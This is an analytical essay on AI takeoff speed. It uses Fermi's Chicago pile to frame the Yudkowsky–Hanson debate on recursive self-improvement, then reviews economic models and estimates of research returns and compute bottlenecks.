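Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact and left readers to work it out, "at least for now". His objection was that fissions are alike, whereas a programmer cannot keep applying the same improvement to the same line of code and has to invent a new one each time. He therefore did not expect an AI to grow along a smooth exponential at a calculable rate. Economists can measure the return on making potato clocks because people make them repeatedly, but discoveries are all different and have no common unit of measurement. He still thought that if improvements led to others regularly enough, one could look at the process very broadly and ask what the average k was.

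An average is useful if k stays roughly constant. It did in the Chicago pile, because the pile used up almost none of its fuel. At half a watt it split about 16 billion atoms a second, and the uranium metal alone contained more than 10²⁸ atoms. Good ideas may run out much faster. *Why AI may not foom* sorts possible improvements by how much they help for the effort they take, and divides them into tiers that each double the quality of the software. A system that is twice as good works twice as fast, so it keeps a steady pace if each tier takes twice as much work as the one before. Progress slows if the work more than doubles, and speeds up if it less than doubles. Measured returns to research are the best evidence of which case holds.

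Small changes in k from round to round can greatly change the outcome. If k starts at 1.1 and falls by 0.01 every round, the number of improvements per round rises by about 70% over ten rounds and then starts to fall. An observer who measured k in the first round and assumed it would stay constant would expect growth to continue forever. k could also rise if each improvement made the system better at finding the next.

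*Why AI may not foom* also objects that thinking does not have to either die out or explode. A person who gets no sudden insight into a problem can fall back on a slower, more thorough search, and presumably an AI could too. This objection is fair for a single mind working on a single problem, but it matters less for a long series of improvements, where the question is whether progress speeds up or slows down over many rounds.

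The largest difference between Fermi and the debaters is that Fermi had measurements. As the pile grew, his team measured the neutron activity near its centre and divided the square of the pile's effective radius by that activity. As k approaches 1, the activity approaches infinity, so the result approaches zero. It was 390 at layer 15, 149 at layer 36, 25 at layer 51 and 9.5 at layer 54. From these values Fermi could predict that it would reach zero at about layer 56.

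The team had also built thirty smaller piles beforehand. Other physicists had reported in May 1942 that about 1% of the neutrons come out late, which was enough to make the reaction easy to control, according to the U.S. Government's report. The early estimates were still well off. The pile reached k = 1 at only three quarters of the height given by the most cautious estimate. Fermi's final prediction was so exact because he could watch k approach 1 and correct his figures along the way.

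In a 2008 comment on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a reader called Tyrrell questioned the comparison with Fermi. He wrote that Fermi had a powerful model and used it to predict that something would happen between layers 56 and 57. In Tyrrell's view, Hanson was the one claiming to have a well-tested body of theory, and Yudkowsky was more like someone warning Fermi that a surprise might upset his calculations. Tyrrell wanted Yudkowsky to say exactly where Hanson's reasoning went wrong. Another commenter replied that Hanson was not like Fermi either, because he had drawn a rough line through a few historical events and a great many possible futures would fit it, but conceded that Yudkowsky had not produced a mathematical or physical model.

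Both commenters were right. The reactor shows that a small change in a steady process can have an enormous effect, which Hanson had no reason to deny. It doesn't show whether AI research has a threshold like the reactor's at layer 56, or where the research stands in relation to it.

### Is there a threshold to cross?

In a pile below k = 1, fresh neutrons from spontaneous fission keep the reaction going, much as people supply fresh ideas in AI research. By the same calculation as before, an AI whose own k was 0.5 would double the number of improvements people make, and one at 0.9 would multiply it by ten. So even on the threshold view, there should be some warning before k reaches 1.

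Christiano doubts that the threshold matters. In 2022 he argued that people already improve AI with whatever tools they have, and that AI will take over parts of this work while people still add value in others. This joint loop of people and machines has a multiplication factor above 1 well before any takeoff. It is slow by human standards but accelerating, so one can forecast a takeoff from the pace of ordinary research, and he expected the acceleration to play out over years. He thought AI that writes code supported his view, because it used much the same styles and tools as human programmers and seemed likely to reach human level at about the same time as AI in other fields.

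As he understood the rival view, an AI first improves the parts of its design that it can handle, then stalls because people made all the rest. Later, perhaps after a single innovation, it can improve enough of itself to continue without people, and it outpaces them. One defender of Yudkowsky's position replied that they mainly expected a threshold other than self-improvement, more like the one that humans crossed and chimpanzees did not. They thought that they or Yudkowsky might have conflated the two thresholds in the past.

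Christiano seems right about the joint loop, but the reactor shows why that doesn't settle the matter. The Chicago pile was above 1 as a whole while its prompt neutrons alone were below 1, and the delayed neutrons set the pace. People may play the same part in AI research. Suppose that every improvement leads to 1.1 others on average, that an AI needs an hour for each improvement it can make alone, and that an improvement takes a month if people have to be involved. (All these figures are invented.)

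| Share of improvements that need people | k for the AI alone | Time for the pace of improvement to double |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 7 months |
| 50% | 0.55 | 3.5 months |
| 20% | 0.88 | 5 weeks |
| 10% | 0.99 | 10 days |
| 5% | 1.045 | 16 hours |

The joint k is 1.1 in every row, and growth doesn't jump when the AI's own k passes 1. Reactors behave the same way. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* notes that a reactor's rate of growth changes smoothly as it passes the point where prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction. But removing the last few percentage points of human involvement affects the speed of growth far more than removing the first fifty. If people's share fell from 20% to 5% over five years, everyone would see the acceleration coming, much as Christiano expects. If it fell that far in a week, because of a sudden gain in resources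 or one key innovation, there would be very little warning.

For the threshold to matter, an AI would have to complete whole rounds of improvement without people, and much faster than people do, even though an experiment that takes a month to run will take a month whoever designs it. The AI's k would have to stay above 1 after the easy ideas had gone, and the last tasks that need people would have to disappear quickly. A local explosion would also require that rivals be unable to use the improvements, but Christiano expected firms to be able to share them as they share ordinary research.

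He also expected that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, and his median guess was about a trillion. If AI doubled the pace of research while it was still of little use for anything else, that would count against his view and be much better evidence for a threshold than the story of the reactor.

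## What changes when a system rewrites the part of itself that does the improving?

In recursion, each round of improvement can change the design of the system doing the improving, whereas Fermi's pile kept the same design from its first doubling to its last. Yudkowsky thought recursion broke with the past more sharply than his other mechanisms and was harder to analyse. He concluded that an AI able to redesign itself would either stop improving almost at once or improve explosively. Hanson thought recursion would only add to the things that can be changed, as many earlier developments had, and doubted that this would be worth much by itself.

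### An ordinary task that changes the improver

In Yudkowsky's example, an AI replaces X, the memory algorithm it uses, with a better one it has found. It then has a better memory for every later task, including any attempt to improve how it learns. The improvement is recursive because the AI's own memory runs on X. For an AI whose memory did not, the better algorithm would be just another product, like a chess program.

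Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursion" for changes to cognitive algorithms, the methods by which a mind perceives, remembers and reasons. Acquiring knowledge and inventing science do not count. He complained that people stretched the term to cover farming, perhaps because "recursive self-improvement" sounds like a compliment. In his 1 December post, reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he wrote that people could not argue about whether farming and rewriting one's own source code behave alike without first admitting that they are different things.

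One reader asked about people editing the genes that build their children's brains. Yudkowsky expected slow returns, since we know little about how genes affect brains and each round takes 18 years. He wrote that a generation with an average IQ of 140 would be a huge event by human standards, but not the feedback loop he had in mind.

Another reader, the programmer Hal Finney, asked what "better" means. A new algorithm might store memories well but retrieve them badly, or give better answers more slowly. Yudkowsky replied that a reasonably sophisticated AI would know which of its other abilities rely on memory and how much each would gain, so it could weigh such trade-offs. An AI without that knowledge would find the job harder, and its programmers would do most of the improving. Finney also asked whether the new memory would start a series of improvements or just make the AI faster, like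 the compiler that optimizes itself once. That depends on how much the poor memory was holding back the work of improving the AI, which the example doesn't specify.

### The protected level

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, a post from before the main debate, Yudkowsky had explained why he thought this was new. In programming, an interpreter is a program that carries out the instructions in another program, and the second program can change completely while the interpreter stays the same. Natural selection, he wrote, has worked like a protected interpreter. It has produced cats and butterflies, but they have not redesigned it.

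Only a few products of evolution, such as cells, DNA and sex, have changed how evolution works. Sex, for instance, exposes new combinations of genes from different parents to selection. Yudkowsky thought a good programmer would come up with ideas of this kind within ten minutes, yet biologists use them to divide the history of life. He took this as a sign that even a crude change to the improver can have large effects.

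The human brain has been the protected level for culture. Writing and science changed how people think, but people still have the same brain areas as the first farmers. Whoever discovered Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, could not rewire their own brain to follow it. Yudkowsky compared this to jumping from island to island on the same legs, and often finding better islands near good ones.

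An AI that could rewrite itself completely would still run on machine code and obey the laws of physics. Those would stay fixed, but they don't search or choose, and every part of the AI that does would be open to change.

The commenter Tim Tyler objected that brains have been shaping brains for millions of years, because intelligent animals choose their mates. Yudkowsky answered that mate choice changes which traits evolution favours but doesn't give it foresight. Early humans didn't choose partners because a slight mutation in the visual cortex would make further useful mutations possible. Tyler's other point, that people think with the help of books and machines, is harder to dismiss. If those count as part of the thinker, the thinker has changed enormously since the Stone Age.

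### Flatline or blow up

Yudkowsky introduced the mathematics with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received after t years is

y = mt,

where m is 10. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, each year's income depends on how much has already built up, and the equation becomes

dy/dt = my,

where m is now the interest rate. The solution is exponential growth, y = e^(mt), for an owner who starts with one unit. A $200 bond at 5% pays $10 a year. Over 50 years the owner who spends the interest receives $500, and the one who reinvests it gains about $2,100. Over 100 years the figures are $1,000 and about $26,000.

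Recursion changes the equation for progress from y = f(t), where progress depends on elapsed time, to dy/dt = f(y), where the rate of progress depends on the progress already made. Yudkowsky used the second equation to explain why he did not expect past trends to continue through such a change, though he did not think that solving it could describe a real self-improving AI.

His argument that the outcome would be extreme has five steps:

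1. Natural selection worked on brains with roughly constant power, and brains improved at a steady or slightly rising pace.
2. Human brains then stayed roughly constant, and they produced knowledge and technology at an exponential or slightly faster pace.
3. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms connects the end of this chain to its beginning, so that its discoveries improve the discoverer.
4. If each improvement leads to too few others, the process soon flatlines. If it leads to enough of them, the process blows up.
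5. Progress at a pace that people would call gradual requires returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, and nothing in the history of brains or technology suggests that they do.

For the first step, he pointed to our ancestors. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate our size, and building them did not take a thousand times as many genes as building chimpanzee brains. So he saw no diminishing returns up to the human level, even though evolution searches blindly.

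The second step is shakier, as he admitted in a postscript. The output of goods has clearly grown exponentially, but he wasn't sure that humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all of earlier history. He also allowed two loopholes. All the curves might change just past the region we know about, or an intelligent search might run into diminishing returns where a blind one had not. He called both loopholes small, but the second looks fairly large because intelligent searchers tend to take the easy improvements first.

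He seems to have missed a problem with the fourth step. He told Hanson that if returns are less than proportional, closing the loop makes progress slower than it was before. That is wrong in the long run. Suppose that without a loop y = √t, so y reaches 10 after 100 years. With the loop, dy/dt = √y, and a system that starts at 1 reaches about 2,600 in the same time. Its percentage growth falls from 100% a year at the start to 10% when y is 100 and about 2% at the end, but it keeps growing without exploding. Any power of y between 0 and 1 gives growth of this general kind, so gradual growth doesn't require a finely tuned exponent, and if it is unlikely, the reason must be something other than the algebra.

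### How narrow is the keyhole?

Yudkowsky thought an AI was unlikely to improve gradually, and called gradual growth a "keyhole" it would have to fly through. Phil Goetz, a commenter, considered this the most important and most controversial claim in the argument. He thought it would convince only someone who assumed no negative feedback anywhere in the process, meaning nothing that slows growth more strongly as it speeds up.

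Yudkowsky asked for an example of a mechanism that slows growth, other than diminishing returns, which he thought history had nearly ruled out. Yudkowsky himself could think of one in the human economy. When times are good, governments and companies add paperwork, which slows growth until someone feels enough pressure to stop the paperwork. But he blamed that on human stupidity and conflicting incentives, and he asked why an AI wouldn't remove any such mechanism from itself.

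Goetz replied that diminishing returns were real and powerful. He argued that knowledge grows exponentially only while it keeps spreading into new subjects. Within a single subject, such as curing cancer or making faster chips, each equal step takes several times the resources of the last, and an AI that kept studying how to improve itself would be working on a single subject. He also expected complexity to slow progress. Societies take on as much complexity as they can manage, so a more capable society has harder problems, and a more capable AI might too. Goetz wanted Yudkowsky to support any claim that an explosion was almost inevitable with equations containing specific numbers.

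Yudkowsky had another answer to the claim that easy improvements run out. Even if they do, he asked, why should they run out at or before the level of a human brain and not far beyond it? This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI must stop near human level, but it doesn't help much with Goetz's point about how fast the AI gets there.

A later commenter objected more simply that m in dy/dt = my can have any value, and no value separates slow growth from fast. y doubles every 17 years if m is 0.04 a year, and every day if m is about 250 a year. The curve is exponential in both cases, so the equation is useful for prediction only with an estimate of m, and Yudkowsky gave none.

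Yudkowsky had already said that he was making no quantitative predictions. A reader called Phil (presumably Goetz again) objected that someone who can't put numbers on a takeoff has no basis for saying that it might take an hour or a day but not six months.

Yudkowsky replied that these are different problems. Predicting an asteroid's exact path is hard, but an astronomer can still estimate how small a gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. He also compared human timescales to livable temperatures. Most of the universe is far too hot or far too cold for us, and we think mild weather is normal only because we live in it. Likewise, he expected most possible rates of self-improvement to look to us like either a standstill or an explosion.

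This also answers the complaint about m, as far as it can be answered. Phil pointed out that people would do all the early work on an AI, possibly for many years, and that it would then depend for a time on the human economy for its parts. Its improvement would therefore start at human speed and have good reason to pass through the range that suits human observers, though it may not stay there for long. Yudkowsky thought it would miss that range because m could be anything from one doubling per million years to one per second, and few of those values would fall within it, but this treats m as if it were chosen at random.

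### Hanson's test against history

If changes to the improver matter most, the largest speed-ups in the past should have coincided with them. Hanson tested this prediction in June 2008 in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*. As he understood Yudkowsky, the largest jumps should have come with new kinds of improver, namely natural selection and then human brains with culture. The next largest should have come with innovations that changed an existing improver, such as cells, sex, writing and science. All other innovations should have mattered less.

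He looked first at the fossil record, where one source listed five dramatic events:

| Event | Billions of years ago |
| --- | --- |
| First cells | 3.8 |
| Thread-like bacteria | 3.5 |
| Single-celled organisms with a nucleus | 1.8 |
| Organisms that (probably) reproduced sexually | 1.1 |
| Animals | 0.6 |

Perhaps two of the five were changes to how evolution works, and none was a new kind of improver. The arrival of human culture seemed to Hanson far less noticeable in the fossil record. Readers objected that humans are easy to notice there, since large mammals disappeared from North America at roughly the time people arrived. Hanson put little weight on the fossils because the record is so poor.

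Hanson trusted the recent evidence more. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry each raised the growth rate by a similar factor, whereas he took Yudkowsky's theory to predict that the first increase would be by far the largest. The causes didn't fit the theory either. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farmers. Hanson thought people began to farm once they knew enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had also appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. He guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough.

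Part of this does not count against Yudkowsky, who in November had himself described writing as a consequence of farming and so did not need it to be the cause. But on his account, two of the three great speed-ups on Hanson's list then began without any change to the brain. The test is also weak because no improver has ever rewritten itself completely, so we can only learn from history what partial changes did. Hanson also questioned whether self-rewriting was as new as Yudkowsky thought. He wrote in November that many important innovations had let people change something they previously had to accept as it was. Each allowed further growth, yet the overall growth rate had hardly ever changed. He asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive. In a comment on the 1 December post, he added that any new thing can look unprecedented or familiar, depending on which features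 one picks out. Yudkowsky replied that the feedback loop was the feature that mattered, and that extending old trends without it was like extrapolating a bird's flight beyond the atmosphere.

### Power without wisdom

Hanson's strongest objection, which does not depend on history, is that an AI may have full power to change its own design and no idea which changes would help. He developed this in 2010 by comparing minds to cities. The land around New York was worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organized, but nobody understands in depth why the city works so well. Hanson did not expect someone to discover a theory of cities and then build a city that was suddenly worth far more than all the others. Minds, like cities, have many parts that depend on one another, so he expected them to improve bit by bit.

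Yudkowsky agreed that power alone would achieve nothing, and said that a weak AI with access to its own code would be like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its brain. On 2 December he wrote that the real explosion would come when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. This was a significant concession, because it makes the explosion depend on an ability that people could watch for, which Phil thought might give them years or decades of warning.

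Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what such an AI would lack. Yudkowsky thought it would lack the right algorithms, while Hanson thought it was more likely to lack knowledge. Hanson's example was Cyc, a hand-built collection of facts and rules. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had earlier built Eurisko, a program that modified its own rules for a while and then ran out of improvements. Lenat concluded that architecture was overrated and that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little. He thought people would have to enter knowledge by hand until a program knew enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson found this plausible, and saw that if it was true, a program could gain much less by rewriting its architecture.

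Cyc stores facts as relations, so that "Bob works as an engineer" links an entry for Bob to an entry for engineers. The company behind Cyc claims 25 million such basic statements, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Yudkowsky denied that this was knowledge. His test was to replace every English name in a program with a random string and see what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, but Cyc would have little left beyond counting and simple logic. Hanson answered that the test was a poor one, because a person couldn't hold a conversation either if every word they heard and spoke were replaced this way.

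Hanson has kept to the general view. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that intelligence consists mainly of having many tools, none of them fully general. He also interprets research on human uniqueness as showing that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear difference in architecture.

Today's language models support part of each position. They depend on an enormous amount of content, as Hanson and Lenat expected, but they learned it from text through a general training procedure. Little of it was entered by hand, an approach Yudkowsky thought hopeless. The commenter luzr came close to predicting this in 2008. He suspected that the code of a working AI would be small and already well optimized, and that the "mind" would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients and connections. Such an AI could gain little by tuning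 its code and might not understand its own network well enough to reorganize it, but he added that it could still build a better successor. Another reader saw no practical difference between building a successor and self-improvement, since an AI that can write a better AI can do so whether or not it calls the result "self".

### Chip designers who run on their own chips

Tyler liked to say that Moore's law was already recursive, because engineers design new chips with computers that contain the old ones. Yudkowsky replied in *Sustained Strong Recursion* with the example of a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single bond that pays $500 a year. The man has used his earnings to increase his earnings, but his income then stays at $100,500 a year. Yudkowsky tested for a real loop by imagining that the man received an unexpected $10,000. This windfall raises his future income if he habitually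 invests half of any money he finds, but makes no lasting difference if he buys a fixed $100 of bonds every year.

Yudkowsky then applied the same test to the chip maker Intel. Suppose its engineers had to work with computers from 1998, or received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, which they could use but not study to learn how they were made. He guessed that neither change would matter much. Chip power, which doubled every 18 months, might double every 19 months with the old computers and every 17 with the new ones. He thought computing power was not what limited Intel's research.

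Now suppose that the engineers are themselves software running on Intel's chips, along with the factories' robots and the rest of the economy. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the next 18 months of work take nine months by the calendar, and the one after that takes four and a half. These intervals add up to only 36 months, however many of them there are. In Yudkowsky's notation, where y is the time the engineers experience and t is calendar time, ordinary exponential progress becomes

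dy/dt = e^y, with the solution y = −ln(C − t),

which goes to infinity when t reaches the constant C. Giving these engineers chips from six doublings ahead would speed up their progress 64-fold. Intel's engineers "running on computers", he wrote, are not like engineers "using computers".

Yudkowsky did not believe the infinity would be reached, because physical limits would intervene. If chip technology stagnated for ten subjective years, the engineers would have to live through all of them, but after eight doublings of their speed, only two weeks would pass on the calendar. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the related point that faster-than-exponential growth in such models would probably end when each round of the loop can't get any shorter. Yudkowsky also considered the example unrealistic and rather dull, since it made the researchers faster without making them smarter.

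Hanson thought it showed very little. He said "recursive" could mean either growth that accelerates or a loop in which each factor helps the next. Under the first meaning, it was an open question whether any given scenario was recursive. Under the second, the loop might not accelerate, and he knew of some that didn't. He also found the model "extremely stark" because it left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include.

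Yudkowsky said he meant neither. He defined recursion as the change from y = F(t) to dy/dt = F(y), and said a system could still be stuck for a billion years after that change if its output was flat. Hanson replied that nobody then knew which AIs would undergo the change, and that calling Engelbart "not recursive enough" made no sense because the definition did not allow for degrees. Yudkowsky then explained that Engelbart's tools had not sped up his engineering enough to yield many further tools. This is a sensible answer, but it shifts the argument from a difference in kind to the strength of the feedback loop, which is what Hanson wanted to argue about.

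The best evidence in the exchange came from a reader called Jed, who had worked at Intel. He reported that chip design relied heavily on simulation, and that progress rose almost in proportion to computing power. He estimated that computers from ten years in the future would make a design cycle run hundreds of times faster. But manufacturing needed physical experiments, which he assumed faster computers would not speed up at all. Yudkowsky said he had not known that Intel depended so much on simulating the physics of its chips.

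Jed's account undermines more than the guess about 17 and 19 months. He said that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, because the extra complexity used up the extra computing power. If so, chip design was a strong feedback loop that neither stalled nor sped up out of control for years. Yudkowsky had suggested that this could happen if Intel spent only what it needed to reach a certain improvement per generation. In that case the steadiness came from a business decision, and an AI with no reason to limit its own improvement would not show it. But the steadiness could also have come from the design problem itself, if each generation of chips was harder to design by about as much as the previous generation had helped.

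## Do reinvested research gains shrink or grow?

Intel's design cycles may have stayed the same length because better tools and harder problems cancelled out. Economists have an equation for this kind of contest. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity, and for AI software it reads

dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1−β).

- A is the level of the software, measured by its efficiency. A doubles when the same result takes half the computing power.
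- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- R is research effort, such as the number of researchers at work.
- λ (lambda) is the benefit of extra effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect it to be lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same team's percentage growth halves every time A doubles. If β is 0, ideas never get harder.
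- c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

### When doublings get shorter

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Putting A in place of R, and letting c absorb the constant of proportionality, gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β).

The percentage growth rate of A is its rate of increase divided by A, or c × A^(λ−β). Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Doublings therefore get shorter if λ is larger than β, that is, if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

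If research effort grows at a steady rate, the ratio r is the number of times A doubles when cumulative effort doubles. At an r of 1.2, doubling cumulative effort makes the software about 2.3 times as efficient.

Now let β be 1 and let the first doubling take six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | The tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
| --- | --- | --- |
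| 0.5 | 11 years | 37 years |
| 0.8 | 21 months | 121 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 2 | 9 hours | 12 months |

Yudkowsky had argued that improvement would be gradual only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate. Steady exponential growth does require an r of exactly 1, but a thousandfold gain still takes years when r is 0.8 or 1.2. The curves are also hard to tell apart for a while. The third doubling ends after 21 months when r is 0.8 and after 16 months when it is 1.2.

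He has a better case in the long run. At an r of 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and any number of them fits into 46 months, so the model reaches infinity less than a year after the tenth doubling. But this could describe something real only if the same returns continued far beyond a thousandfold gain.

The table also shows that an r above 1 is not enough for FOOM. Even at an r of 2, the whole run takes a year. The first two doublings take nine months, while the last five take only 11 days. The run would finish within weeks only if r were high or the first doubling were already short.

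The value of r determines only whether successive doublings get faster or slower. The size of the change also depends on β. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, sets r to 1.25 by default, with λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32. Each doubling then takes 95% as long as the last, so if the first takes six months, ten take 47 months in total. With the same r and a β of 1, ten doublings take 31 months.

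### Yudkowsky's open problem

In 2008 Yudkowsky had declined to make quantitative predictions. Five years later Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, presented the size of the returns as an open problem. He asked how much an AI gains in thinking ability if it invests its thinking in better algorithms, faster computers or more of them, and whether those gains can pay for further gains. He wanted each side of the debate to write down its curve of returns and say which historical observations would refute it. He set out three possibilities, using the reactor's k as a label:

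- In the "fizzle", k is below 1. The argument is that most problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so returns follow the logarithm of the work invested. A million units of work yield a gain of about 14, and adding those 14 to the million leaves the next result at about 14. Even an artificial John von Neumann, the great mathematician, would achieve less than the original because the easy discoveries are gone.
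- In the "combustion", k is slightly above 1. The world economy already consists of clever agents who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI gradually takes over more of the thinking, and the growth rate rises over a period that gives people some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed this rough view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.
- In the "explosion", k is far above 1 and the rounds are short. The argument is the one from 2008, that an AI can redesign its own mind and people cannot.

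Yudkowsky hoped only to learn which broad case applied, and did not expect anyone to calculate the outcome as exactly as Fermi had. He also thought economics was a better guide than physics, because an AI that met an obstacle would look for a way around it, unlike a pile of uranium, which does not push the cadmium rod back out.

The chain reaction ends when the reactor's k is below 1, but software keeps improving when the economists' r is below 1, though at a falling percentage rate. This is because AI researchers who have found one improvement can look for the next, whereas a split atom cannot split the same way again.

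Yudkowsky quoted a 2010 survey by Anders Sandberg that found a notable lack of models of an intelligence explosion. Economists have since built many. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces this literature to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones on AI and economic growth, and to a 2023 model of AI takeoff by Tom Davidson.

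### What the data say about r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works if both have settled into steady exponential growth. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) showed that the estimate can be badly wrong if they haven't.

Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. For A, they converted its gains in playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into the extra computing speed that would have had the same effect. For R, they counted the tests its developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. When they fitted the full equation to 255 measurements, allowing for random fluctuations and sudden jumps, r came out at 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15, which is too close to 1 to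 rule out a true value above it.

For four other fields, they had only an average rate of progress, and they measured effort by counting the authors who published on the subject. They started from very broad assumptions about λ and β and updated them using that one figure.

| Field | Period | Middle estimate of r | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
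| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true) | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning under constraints) | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four middle estimates are above 1, but three of the ranges extend below it. The ranges also depend on the equation being correct and on the number of authors being a good measure of effort, and there is too little data to test either assumption. The field with the best data has the lowest estimate.

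For the United States economy as a whole, Erdil and colleagues estimated r at about 0.25. Even there, they could not statistically rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Researcher numbers and productivity had risen together so steadily that 66 yearly observations gave only about as much information as three for estimating λ and β separately.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew a more confident conclusion in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They found that AI software had probably improved faster than the number of human researchers had grown. In their model, this means that AI able to fully automate its own development might produce dramatically better AI within months, even on a fixed amount of hardware.

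Estimates of r that count only people as research effort are probably too high. AI companies were buying far more chips for experiments during the same years, and some of the progress these estimates credit to researchers must have come from the chips. AI researchers on fixed hardware would not get additional chips. Erdil and colleagues list this problem among the ways a measure of effort can mislead.

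Cunningham and colleagues count experimental computing as part of research effort. They take software efficiency, researchers and chips each to have roughly tripled every year, which gives

r ≈ ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

This is exactly on the threshold only because they rounded three uncertain figures to the same number. The estimates of software progress they list range from 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of large models to tenfold for the whole development process. Dividing these by the same growth in effort gives an r between 0.8 and 2.1.

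### When AI does only part of the research

Today's AI does not do all the research, so doubling software efficiency does not double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much effort rises. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Past data suggest that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, progress can sustain its own acceleration only if those points double research effort, which requires about 15% more effort per point.

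The actual figure comes from a rough calculation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025. The company's engineers later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, so doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only about half. This feedback speeds up research, but not enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

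The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think that the engineers overestimated their gain, and labour is only one part of research effort. But the figure is an average since early 2025, and each point of ability seems to be worth more than the last, so the current gain may be above that average. The 15% threshold is also uncertain. If software improves tenfold a year, all else equal, the threshold falls to about 7% and the conclusion reverses. The calculation is more useful for showing what to measure than for settling whether the loop is already self-sustaining.

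The loop can also run through the rest of the economy, because better AI earns money that pays for more chips and research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors, where progress in each helps the others. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere leads to infinite output within six years. An r below 1 is therefore less of an obstacle, because other sectors can supply some of the missing feedback. However, building factories and chips is slower than copying software.

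### Experiments need hardware

Researchers test most AI ideas by training a model, which takes chips as well as thought. If better software lets the same chips run a thousand times as many AI researchers, they still have to share those chips for experiments. How much this slows them depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a firm that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of computing to labour by σ%.

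Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the standard formula for this. With K for research computing and L for thinking, whether by people or AI, effective research effort is

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where γ is the weight given to computing. (At a σ of exactly 1, it becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).) The following table holds computing fixed, gives both inputs equal weight and shows how much F rises when thinking increases.

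| σ | Ten times the thinking | A thousand times | Unlimited thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.08 times | 1.08 times | 1.08 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 2.9 times | 17 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times | no limit |

Almost all the extra thinking is wasted when σ is low. If σ is high, thinking can largely make up for scarce chips, for instance because researchers choose better experiments or learn as much from smaller ones.

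Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for an explosion on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, r must still exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight of thinking must exceed 1, so r must exceed 2 if the weights are equal. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They find this last condition implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then also produce an explosion.

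The dividing line at a σ of 1 determines only whether research effort has a limit as thinking grows without bound. With a σ of 0.9 and equal weights for thinking and computing, effort could still rise 512-fold before reaching its limit, which almost anyone would call an explosion. More thinking can raise effort only a little if σ is well below 1 and computing has a large weight.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to staff, these AI developers greatly increased the computing they used per employee. The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

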